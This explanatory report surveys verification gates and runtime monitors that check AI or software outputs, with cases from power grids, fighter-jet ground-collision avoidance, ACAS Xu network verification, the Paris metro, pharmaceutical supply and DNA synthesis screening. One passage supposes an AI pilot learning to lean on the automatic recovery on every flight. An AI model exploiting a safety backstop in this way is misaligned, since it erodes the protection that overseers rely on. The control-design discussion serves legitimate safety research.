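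Tekeler and colleagues calculated a certified ceiling on how good any dispatch could be, without searching for the best one. They measured value as the benefit to customers minus generation costs and penalties for breaking limits. Their method carries ranges through the whole calculation. For example, if one generator can produce 0 to 50 MW and another 20 to 60 MW, their total is between 20 and 110 MW. For every grid size up to 617 buses, the ceiling was on average less than 4 percent above the true optimum, though the gap reached 23 percent in one case. At 617 buses, the method was on average 15,000 times as fast as Gurobi. The largest grid took about 24 seconds per time period.

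An owner could use such a ceiling to calculate the most a gated system could be losing while it runs. If no dispatch can be worth more than £104,000, and the AI proposes one worth £100,000 that passes the gate, the loss is at most £4,000. The owner can work this out without finding the best dispatch.

Two simplifications limit what this method can certify. The DC model can't reveal voltage problems, and Tekeler and colleagues treated each time period separately, so they ignored limits on how fast generators can change their output.

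### Neural networks with a proven worst case

Guarantees about voltage need the AC model. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a conventional solver on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They then calculated how badly each network could break the grid's limits for any demand between 60 and 100 percent of the nominal level at each bus. They also trained some of the networks with a penalty for the estimated worst-case violation.

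They compared two designs. A *power network* predicts the generator settings, and a conventional calculation then works out the voltages and flows. A *voltage network* predicts every voltage directly, which is much faster. The results for the 793-bus grid show what each design gives up:

| | Power network | Voltage network, ordinary training | Voltage network, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
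| Cost optimality | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Speed against the conventional solver | 140 times | 60,397 times | 60,397 times |
| Accuracy of power delivered at each bus | 100% | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven ceiling on voltage violations | Generators only | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The violations are fractions of the nominal voltage, so 0.05 means 5 percent of that voltage beyond the permitted band. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operational limits as verified, by which they mean that they proved a ceiling on each violation. The networks may still exceed the limits. A ceiling of 0.35 is far too high for a real grid, and they acknowledge that it might need to be lowered before widespread use.

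Worst-case training made the network much easier to analyse and reduced the proven upper limit on violations by a factor of about 150, but the largest violation in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The method helped more on the smallest grid, where the proof ruled out all line overloads.

Across the four grids, the extra training changed the voltage networks' cost optimality by between −2.0 and +1.4 percentage points and made their training at most 42 percent longer. The weak guarantee is a bigger obstacle than this performance penalty. The proofs also assume an intact grid, so they don't cover the N-1 rule. An operator needs both voltage and failures covered, but Tekeler and colleagues included only failures, and Giraud and colleagues included only voltage.

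A network with an imperfect guarantee can be trained on stricter limits than the real ones. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) derives a ceiling on how far the limits can be violated and uses it to decide how much to tighten them before training. If the ceiling were 1 percent of the nominal voltage and the permitted band were 95 to 105 percent, the network would train on 96 to 104 percent. As with the 5 MW margin, a looser ceiling requires tighter training limits, which leave less room for cheap power.

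An output gate needs no such ceiling. The power network already relies on a conventional calculation of voltages and flows, so a gate could compare those values with the limits and call the conventional solver whenever a proposal fails. If the solver takes time T and the gate rejects a share r of proposals, the average time is

T/140 + r × T.

With 1 percent of proposals rejected, this arrangement is 58 times as fast as the solver alone. With 10 percent rejected, it is only 9 times as fast, and even a network 60,000 times as fast as the solver would raise that to no more than 10. The acceptance rate therefore matters much more than the network's raw speed. Handling a rejected proposal takes slightly longer than running the solver alone, so the solver still has to be fast enough to meet the operator's deadline.

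Central dispatch is a difficult market for AI because mature optimisation programs already do the job, and the neural network's dispatch plans cost about 1 percent more. On a grid that spends £1 million an hour on generation, that is roughly £10,000 extra an hour. An operator whose solver finishes on time has little reason to switch. AI is more useful where the solver is too slow, for example when planners want to examine thousands of possible days.

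### When doing nothing is unsafe

A gate also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects a proposal. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on a simulated 14-bus grid. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, the shield blocked the action and did nothing instead. Each stress test included a forced line failure and lasted up to 200 steps.

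| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but lines still reached 114 percent of their limits. A robot can often stop, but a grid that has just lost a line may stay overloaded if nobody acts, so the backup controller has to be able to fix the overload. The two-level controller, which chooses a general goal for the grid's layout before the shield checks the action, rarely proposed an action the shield had to block.

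On a larger grid that was new to the controllers, the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a shield. Its peak loading was 88 percent, against 87 percent for the two-level controller with a safety filter, so the safeguards made almost no difference there. Malik's results are weak evidence because the averages come from about 20 runs, and the paper gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place but 59 lines in another, too few lines to connect that many buses.

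*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared benchmark for several learned controllers operating one grid, which may allow better comparisons. Some of the team work at the French grid operator RTE.

### SAGEflex and a thousand homes

SAGEflex, one of the projects ARIA funded at Oxford, focuses on devices at the edge of the grid, such as home batteries, electric cars and heat pumps. Small changes in when millions of them use power could replace several large power plants, but a central computer can't realistically collect data from every device and send each one instructions. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* cites an estimate from an International Energy Agency initiative that smart flexibility could save $270 billion worldwide on strengthening networks by 2040.

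The researchers wanted to use *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn to act well together. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, told the University of Oxford that the lack of rigorous safeguards was "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". They planned first to develop test problems of increasing difficulty, then to build a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and finally to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper design.

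The main result so far is a training method. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard 123-bus test network, with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. Each device had its own small neural network, which chose every 15 minutes how much power to use or supply. It used only local information, such as the price, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the home, and didn't communicate with other devices.

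Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the grid as a black box, but Zhou and colleagues used its known equations. During training, an AC model calculated how a change in each device's power would affect the voltages. In simplified form, the controllers minimised

cost + λ × (violation of the limits),

and the training program raised λ as long as violations continued. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, and across the tests the method was up to 10 times as fast as standard multi-agent methods.

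Over a single day, controllers trained only on prices spent $4,452, but many sold power during the same high-priced hours and pushed the voltage to 8.6 percent above nominal, past the 5 percent limit. Controllers trained with the network's limits spent $4,724, 6.1 percent more, and the voltage peaked at just under 6 percent above nominal. That reduced the violation by about three-quarters, and removing the rest would probably have cost more.

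Over 31 test days, the constrained controllers were still about 12 percent cheaper than a simple baseline. That baseline was easy to beat because its batteries stayed idle and its generators always ran at full power.

GradMAP has no verifier, so its results don't yet show how much overhead a gate would add. One simple gate would be an *operating envelope*, a range of power within which each home may draw or supply electricity. The network operator calculates ranges that keep the network within its limits whatever combination the homes choose, and each home then checks only that it stays within its own range. This takes almost no computing in the home, but it can waste capacity. If two homes share a 10 kW cable and each may draw 5 kW, a car that needs 8 kW has to wait even when the other home needs only 2 kW. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the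 Grid Edge* (2026) addresses this by coordinating the ranges of different customers.

Either approach needs an accurate model of the local network, and Zhou and colleagues assume that whoever trains the controllers has one. Old records can make such a model expensive to build. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), by Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, describes a workshop on a generative AI system that would organise old records of grid equipment and fill in missing information. Participants warned that invented data could introduce safety-critical errors. Such errors would carry over into a gate's world model.

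### What operators use AI for and what they ask of it

Most AI in control rooms gives people information. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning for forecasts and for recommendations to staff. A tool from the US research institute EPRI (2026) lets operators ask questions in plain English and picks out the most important alarms. NESO is working with Tapestry, an Alphabet project, on a control-room programme named Volta, which NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes as decision support. Utility Dive reports that utilities also use AI to forecast the weather, manage trees near power lines and coordinate customers' devices.

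AI has automatically controlled real equipment at some data centres. In a British trial, software cut the power use of a cluster of 96 AI chips by more than a third in under a minute without disrupting critical work, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology Successfully Demonstrates the Ability of Data*. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes similar control of a 130 kW cluster. A mistake at this scale mainly delays computing jobs. But if a 1,000 MW site cut its power use by a third in a minute, demand on the grid would fall by 333 MW, the kind of sudden change that worries NERC. A specification for large sites would therefore have to limit both how much power they use and how fast that can change.

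Regulators haven't settled what evidence to require before AI may control a grid. Version 2 of Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) calls for oversight and assurance in proportion to the risk. It also proposes a technical sandbox, a controlled setting where companies could test AI before live use. Participants in a workshop on equipment records wanted staff to be able to challenge the AI's outputs and see how uncertain they are. They also wanted a full record of what the AI changed and why, and evidence that it works reliably on different kinds of equipment. These requests are not Ofgem policy. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) reports that a later workshop, on investment decisions, concluded that successful adoption "is not about creating autonomous decision-makers".

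An output gate would meet some of these demands. Ofgem's guidance states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested", whereas conventional systems may be. The gate is conventional software, so engineers could test it fully. It could also record every proposal and the reason for each rejection. But even with a proof, staff would need training and someone would have to decide who is responsible for an accident, so the lack of safeguards that Morstyn describes is probably only part of what holds adoption back.

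### Advice, edge devices or central dispatch

Advising operators comes first among the uses of AI because it is already in use. The case for gated AI is weaker here, because a person makes the decision and unverified tools can already compete for the job. A verifier could still help. Software could show a recommendation to switch off a line only after checking it against the failure of any single component, so operators would not have to consider dangerous suggestions. This helps only when a person has time to decide, and some of the disturbances NERC describes are too fast for that.

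AI is most likely to act automatically behind a gate in edge devices. One faulty heat pump does little damage, and an operator can start with a single street and compare it with others. No central solver currently runs these devices in real time, so the alternative is often a fixed timer or a bigger cable. The main danger is thousands of devices making the same mistake at once, as simulated controllers did when they followed prices alone. Limits on each home can address this if the network model is accurate, but a long trial on a real network would be much stronger evidence than GradMAP's simulated month.

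Central dispatch will probably adopt guaranteed-safe AI last, even though its physics is the best understood. Conventional solvers already work well, a mistake could black out a region, and nobody has yet combined the AC model, the N-1 rule and a tight guarantee on a large grid. Emergency responses to line failures could be an exception, because a guarantee might let operators use line capacity that they now hold in reserve.

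Grids are therefore a reasonable early domain for gated AI, but a less certain one than software. The cost figures are encouraging. A safety margin cost a few percent in the worked example, and removing most of the voltage violation cost about 6 percent in the SAGEflex simulation. Neither figure comes from a gated system on a real grid, so they don't establish how large a margin an operator would need with real customers, inverters and attackers.

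## Aviation, rail and supply chains in service and in trial

Power grids don't yet have gated AI in service, but fighter aircraft and metro trains have used similar safeguards for years. Although these safeguards overrule human pilots and ordinary software rather than AI, they show how well such an arrangement works and what evidence authorities want before allowing it.

### A computer that can overrule a fighter pilot

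The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

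In the Simplex architecture's terms, the pilot is the unverified controller and the automatic pull-up is the backup. The software compares the aircraft's GPS position and projected path with a digital map of the terrain, and starts the recovery, in AFRL's words, "at the last instant". According to Aerospace Testing International, the system first prompts the pilot to act, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

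Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would get in their way. The developers therefore gave avoiding collisions a lower priority than ensuring that the system did not endanger the aircraft or impede the pilot.

A simple calculation shows why late recovery helps. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant 200 metres per second and can pull up along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres. Pulling out of a dive at angle θ then costs

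1,000 × (1 − cos θ) metres of height.

That is 134 metres for a 30-degree dive but only 4 metres for a 5-degree one, so a pilot can fly low and fairly level without triggering the recovery. A system that only warns has to leave time for the pilot to react. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 100 metres a second. If the pilot needs two seconds, the alarm has to sound at 334 metres instead of 134, and it would go off during many dives that the pilot has under control.

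The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from testing rather than proof. In trials that ended in 2010, it carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the trials matched real flying, they rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 recoveries with 95 percent confidence. Guaranteed-safe AI would also need a proof that the recovery works whenever the model of the aircraft and terrain is accurate.

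AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 F-16s and 12 pilots since September 2014. In one of these cases, described by Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, a trainee lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system pulled the F-16 up. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 people, 14 aircraft and $530 million over the remaining life of the Air Force's F-16s. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

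Counts of saves don't measure how often Auto GCAS intervened needlessly, but other forces have wanted it too. The Marine Corps pushed for a similar system on its older Hornets after seeing Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots, according to Naval Aviation News (2026). That version needed its own trials, with 177 test points, as Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reports. The Navy will also put Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. The Navy wrote in its budget request that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Israel is buying it for its F-16s for tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). Even with this record, the system is reaching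 the Navy's newer jets more than a decade after it reached the F-16.

### What verification found in ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in a thousandth of the storage space. Each network takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and outputs advice to turn weakly or strongly to either side, or not to turn.

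Most verification of these networks concerns single answers. A typical theorem is that the network commands a turn whenever an approaching aircraft is directly ahead. This doesn't establish that the two aircraft will miss each other, because the advice may change a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters by working backwards from the collisions:

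1. They rounded all positions, headings and speeds, so that the networks could receive only a limited number of different inputs.
2. They divided all possible near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet at the same altitude, into 1,267,200 cases.
3. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there.
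4. They repeated this until no earlier state was left, which proves the case impossible, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart. The networks start giving advice at that distance, so such a path is a real way to crash.

Bak and Tran tested the networks under easy conditions, in which the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly and the other aircraft flew straight. The search still found collisions within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also produced some. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of another approaching from behind when the networks turned it back into the other's path.

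When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks could still steer the aircraft into a collision.

Random testing would easily miss some of these failures. Bak and Tran also simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. About 93 percent of the different-altitude batches would therefore contain no collisions, and a developer who ran just one of them would probably conclude that the networks were safe.

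The networks were an early prototype, so these failures don't show that the original table is unsafe. The work also suggests that engineers could fix the problem by keeping the rounding in the aircraft's software, so that the proof covers the software that flies, though this usually makes the advice slightly worse. The approach works for networks of any size, but only if they have few inputs, so it wouldn't suit a network that reads camera images. A proof for real use would also have to allow for sensor errors, slow responses and an intruder that turns.

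### Approval as the price of entry

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues write in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that authorities can't certify networks like these for aircraft unless engineers exhaustively verify them. It is less clear what evidence would be enough. EASA has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Its 2025 proposal responds to the EU's AI Act by adding detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular fields of aviation.

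Run-time assurance lets engineers certify only a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex architecture, instead of verifying the network. The standards body ASTM describes this arrangement in its practice F3269, but aviation authorities don't have to approve an aircraft just because it follows the standard.

In an open market, a proof is an extra cost that rivals can avoid. In aviation, no company can sell its product without acceptable evidence, so rivals have to pay for evidence too. Suppose the proof costs €5 million and an approved product would earn €20 million before that cost. The project is worth attempting if the chance of approval is above 25 percent. If AI-written proofs cut the cost to €1 million, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. Clearer rules and cheaper proofs can therefore both bring companies into the market, and unclear rules can keep out a safe, profitable product.

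### Driverless trains in Paris

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, became interested in proof through a train-protection system with more than 60,000 lines of code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that engineers translated the code into a formal model and found about 20 unsafe scenarios before the system entered service in 1989.

Engineers used the *B method* to develop all the safety-critical software for the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998. Engineers using this method start from a mathematical specification, refine it step by step into a program, and prove that every step preserves the required properties. A tool then translates the result into ordinary code.

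A simplified rule shows what they have to prove. Let L be the furthest point a train may reach, R the rear of the train ahead and m a safety margin. The software must always keep

L + m ≤ R.

The engineers prove that if this is true before an update, it is still true afterwards. If the train ahead can only move forwards, R never falls and the proof is easy. But if that train can roll back by up to 5 metres, the proof fails until the engineers allow for this, for example by adding 5 metres to the margin. Trying to prove the rule therefore exposes an assumption that a tester might never question.

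The models had 110,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of code, though Bonvoisin gives 150,000. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message on a system safety mailing list, the engineers had 27,800 statements to prove. The tools proved almost 92 percent automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months proving the remaining 2,250 or so. seL4's correctness proof took 11 person-years, but this comparison overstates the metro's advantage, because the metro figure leaves out the work of writing the models and the proofs cover only safety-critical functions.

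Testers found no bugs in this software once the proofs were complete, and in 2009 it was still at version 1.0. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes more than 25 years of reliable service. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has an interest in the claim, but RATP also put other train-control systems developed with B into use between 2010 and 2013.

Line 14 already has much of the structure of a verification gate. One part of the software drives the train and chooses a stopping target, which RATP doesn't class as safety-critical. The proved part limits how far and how fast the train may go. An AI system could take over the driving without anyone redoing the proof.

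The protection reduces capacity slightly. A train travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 1 metre per second every second stops within 200 metres. If the software assumes the train slows by only 0.8 metres per second every second, to allow for wet rails, it must reserve 250 metres, and trains must run 2.5 seconds further apart. On a line with a train every 90 seconds, that reduces the service from 40 trains an hour to about 39.

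RATP had less success with B for *interlocking*, the system that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Bonvoisin writes that the language was too far from signalling engineers' usual skills, and that no supplier used it for computerised interlocking. RATP instead chose a tool that automatically checks a model of the interlocking, and used it on several installations between 2009 and 2013. A proof method can therefore work technically and still fail to spread because it is too far from the skills of the engineers who need it.

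The route to approval is well established. The European standard for railway software highly recommends formal methods at the two highest safety levels. Since 2002, French rules have also required an independent assessor and a comparison with a reference system. RATP promotes formal methods in its calls for tender and runs its own proofs on suppliers' code. It can run these proofs while the suppliers are still testing, which shortens projects. Line 14's supplier, now part of Siemens, later used B for all its safety-critical train software. Its engineers concluded that B was cheaper than conventional development when they included the cost of validation.

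### Six uses in pharmaceutical supply chains

Supply chain management, Nora Ammann's example of a domain suited to gated AI, has the further advantage that a bad plan rarely hurts anyone at once, so people often have days to correct it. SAILS, a project that ARIA funded and the start-up HASH leads, looked for uses in the supply of medicines. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn supply-chain processes into mathematical models, and describes six uses in detail:

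| Use | What the AI would do | What the specification would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in transit | Reroute or pause a shipment | Delivering products that a temperature breach has spoiled |
| Moving from laboratory to factory | Recommend settings such as mixing time | Settings outside validated limits |
| Managing suppliers | Request audits or move orders | Changes that interrupt critical supply |
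| Production planning | Recommend production rates and other planning figures | Plans that exceed staff or equipment limits |
| Capacity over 5–10 years | Recommend opening or closing sites | A serious shortage of a critical product |
| Responding to disruption | Move stock or speed up deliveries | Breaches of regulations or disproportionate harm to some patients |

Temperature control is probably the best fit for a guarantee, because scientists understand how products warm up and the requirement is often a numerical range, such as 2 to 8°C. ARIA cites an estimate that temperature breaches cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year.

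Even so, the specification can be wrong. One of HASH's proposed rules says the AI must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. Suppose a hospital may soon run out of a drug, and a faster route would raise the risk of a breach from 1 to 2 percent but cut the chance of running out from 30 to 5 percent. The rule forbids the faster route, although most hospitals would probably want it.

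The world model is a bigger problem. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the project's leaders, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says that a process that appears to have 10 steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches. Much of the knowledge exists only in experts' heads, and suppliers may refuse to share their data. Engineers can't build a sound over-approximation if nobody can tell them which outcomes are missing. For ten-year plans, HASH expects to offer only probabilities that depend on the assumptions.

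However, the competition is weak, because planners rely on spreadsheets, spare stock and meetings. A gate that takes an hour to check a plan would often be fast enough. Vilkinsons argues that unverified AI with 99 percent accuracy isn't good enough for this work. At that rate, a distributor that makes 500 shipping decisions a month would get about five wrong.

Many of the professionals HASH interviewed wanted to check, change and approve what the AI proposed, and didn't want full automation soon. When they can't follow the AI's reasoning, they often repeat the analysis by hand, so it saves them no work. A certificate could spare them some of this repeated analysis, but only for properties they agree are the right ones. HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. Its suggested path to deployment begins with joining up company data and ends with automatic action.

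### Where AI could go behind a gate

| Domain | Quality of the world model | Main rival | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground | Good, with mapped terrain and a known aircraft | A pilot with warnings | Military flight tests |
| Avoiding other aircraft with a neural network | Good for the aircraft's own motion, weaker for what others do | The original table | European rules still in development |
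| Driverless metros | Very good, with fixed tracks and known trains | Conventional driving software | Established standards and independent assessors |
| Pharmaceutical supply | Weak, with missing data and unwritten rules | Planners with spreadsheets | Company approval within medicines regulation |

Metros have the strongest guarantee but little reason to use AI. Conventional software already drives the trains, so the gains from AI may be limited to saving some energy or recovering from delays faster. An operator that wanted those gains could try AI with less new verification than in any of the other domains here.

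Aircraft have more to gain, but Auto GCAS's record with human pilots doesn't show how safe it would be with an AI pilot. Human pilots try to avoid the ground, so they rarely trigger the recovery, but an AI that learned to rely on it might trigger it on every flight. If the recovery failed once in 1,000 attempts, which the trials can't rule out, an AI that triggered it once per flight would have about a 39 percent chance of crashing within 500 flights. Engineers would need proof that the recovery works, or far more tests, before they let an AI depend on it. Military aircraft are likelier to come first, because armed forces already use the system and can run those tests.

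Supply chains will probably adopt AI sooner than aircraft will, but without a strict guarantee at first. Software can check hard limits such as temperatures and expiry dates long before a company has a complete world model, and a human planner can approve the rest. The company can then extend the model one product or site at a time and let the AI act alone only where the model has proved reliable.

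## DNA synthesis screening and what can be guaranteed

Software can check DNA against a list of dangerous sequences before it ships, just as it can check medicines against a temperature limit. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen orders this way. A researcher sends them a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one *nucleotide*, and receives the molecule by post. Most customers want the DNA for work such as vaccines or diagnostic tests, but a malicious customer could use it to make a pathogen.

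Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI often suggest a verification gate at DNA synthesis, because a dangerous sequence designed by an AI system is only text until someone makes the molecule. Critics cite the same example to argue that the approach requires biological modeling that is impossible. They disagree partly because "safe DNA synthesis" can mean three different guarantees.

### How companies screen orders

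*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual process:

1. When a customer opens an account, the company verifies their identity and basic legitimacy.
2. When the customer places an order, the company checks the delivery and payment details. Software also compares the sequence with *sequences of concern*, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software flags the order, staff investigate who will use the DNA and for what.
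4. The company fills the order or refuses it.

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Nothing is shipped, so the check has to happen before the machine starts.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily. They account for an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*). The survey *Screening State of Play* found that practice varies between companies. However, the standards are converging. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares international, British, American and industry rules from 2024 and 2025, all of which expect companies to identify every customer and to verify a legitimate use for any sequence of concern.

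The US rules used to rely mainly on suppliers' own declarations. An executive order of May 2025 called for stricter ones, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers.
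- These suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

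The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The benchtop rule is structured like a verification gate, but NIST will verify screening services by testing them against standards and simulating attacks, without requiring a mathematical proof.

Privately funded laboratories are exempt, though two bills in Congress could cover them. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the policy covers new synthesizers but not the many already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money. The European Union's draft Biotech Act may also require customer checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers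 may adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

### What screening costs

Checking customers costs much more than checking sequences. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite these figures for gene-length orders:

| | Sequence check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Flagged order | £0.53 | £73 |

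If the £0.95 average includes flagged orders, at most about 1.3 percent of orders can be flagged, because at £73 each, that share alone would account for the full £0.95. This limit is rough because the two figures come from different publications. Many flagged orders are false alarms. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many respondents, in comments to the US government, called the manual review of false alarms the greatest cost of screening.

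Screening also makes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. At a penny per letter, a gene of 1,000 letters costs £10, and £1.05 of screening adds about 10 percent. If the price of DNA halves, the same screening adds 21 percent. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists this cost pressure among the barriers to wider screening, along with a lack of expertise and the need to protect customers' trade secrets.

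AI can reduce the cost of customer checks. Acelas and colleagues had five language models and two human experts investigate 41 customers who had supposedly ordered sequences of concern. The best model decided correctly whether to raise a concern in 90.2 percent of checks, compared with 89.0 percent for the experts. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's final decision. At the assumed wage of $54 an hour, the experts took about 16 minutes per customer, while the models averaged less than two. Neither figure includes waiting for a customer to send more documents, which may cause the longest delays. An error rate of about 10 percent is far too high for a guarantee, and no check of public records can prove what a customer intends.

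Baum and colleagues tackle false alarms in the sequence check. Their free, automated system, SecureDNA, cuts controlled sequences into short overlapping *windows* and looks for exact matches in each order. If β is the set of controlled windows, β′ the set of variants that would probably still work, and α the set of windows found in harmless sequences, the database contains

(β ∪ β′) \ α,

which means everything in β or β′ that isn't also in α. Suppose the controlled windows are GATT, TACA and CCGT, but GATT also occurs in a harmless plant. The database then keeps only TACA and CCGT, so an order for the plant's DNA raises no alarm. Real windows of DNA have 30 or 42 letters, so chance matches are rare. A random 30-letter window would match one of a billion database entries about once in a billion tries. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million nucleotides of DNA from suppliers in the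 United States, Europe and China, and report very few false alarms.

Coverage is harder to improve. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank IFP, proposes that more than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for this target. The target is more demanding than the industry group's 80 percent figure makes it look, because it counts companies, while the industry figure measures the amount of DNA. If five large companies made 80 percent of the DNA and twenty small ones made the rest, screening by the large ones alone would cover only 20 percent of companies. The roadmap also calls for 90 percent of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and for DNA to remain cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

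### Three meanings of a safe synthesizer

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagined a future in which DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". What such a proof would need depends on what it has to establish:

| Guarantee | The machine makes a sequence only if | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced screening | Correctly working screening software has approved it | Verified software and tamper-resistant hardware |
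| Approved list | It is on a list of permitted sequences | The same, and a board to compile the list |
| Proven harmlessness | It cannot harm anyone | A sound model of the relevant biology |

Enforced screening and an approved list are problems of software and hardware. Only proven harmlessness requires the machine's proof to cover biology.

### Enforcing the check

For enforced screening, engineers would have to prove two statements about every sequence s:

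- If the machine makes s, the screening software has approved s.
- If the software has approved s, no window of s is in the database.

Together these imply that the machine never makes a sequence containing a listed window. The work on Signal and the 123 libraries suggests that proofs about this kind of software are now practical. But Baum and colleagues point out that software alone can't control a synthesizer whose hardware isn't locked. The machine must be physically unable to start without a valid approval, and the connection between the check and the synthesis equipment must resist tampering.

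Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the defence just to disable the machine, and they list proofs of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Andrew Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

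These are serious objections to a complete guarantee, but they matter less when the threat is an AI system that can reach the synthesizer only over a network. Proofs about the software can rule out purely digital attacks if the hardware works as designed. Protection against a person with tools depends on locks, sensors and inspections. Engineers can estimate how reliable these are but cannot yet prove it.

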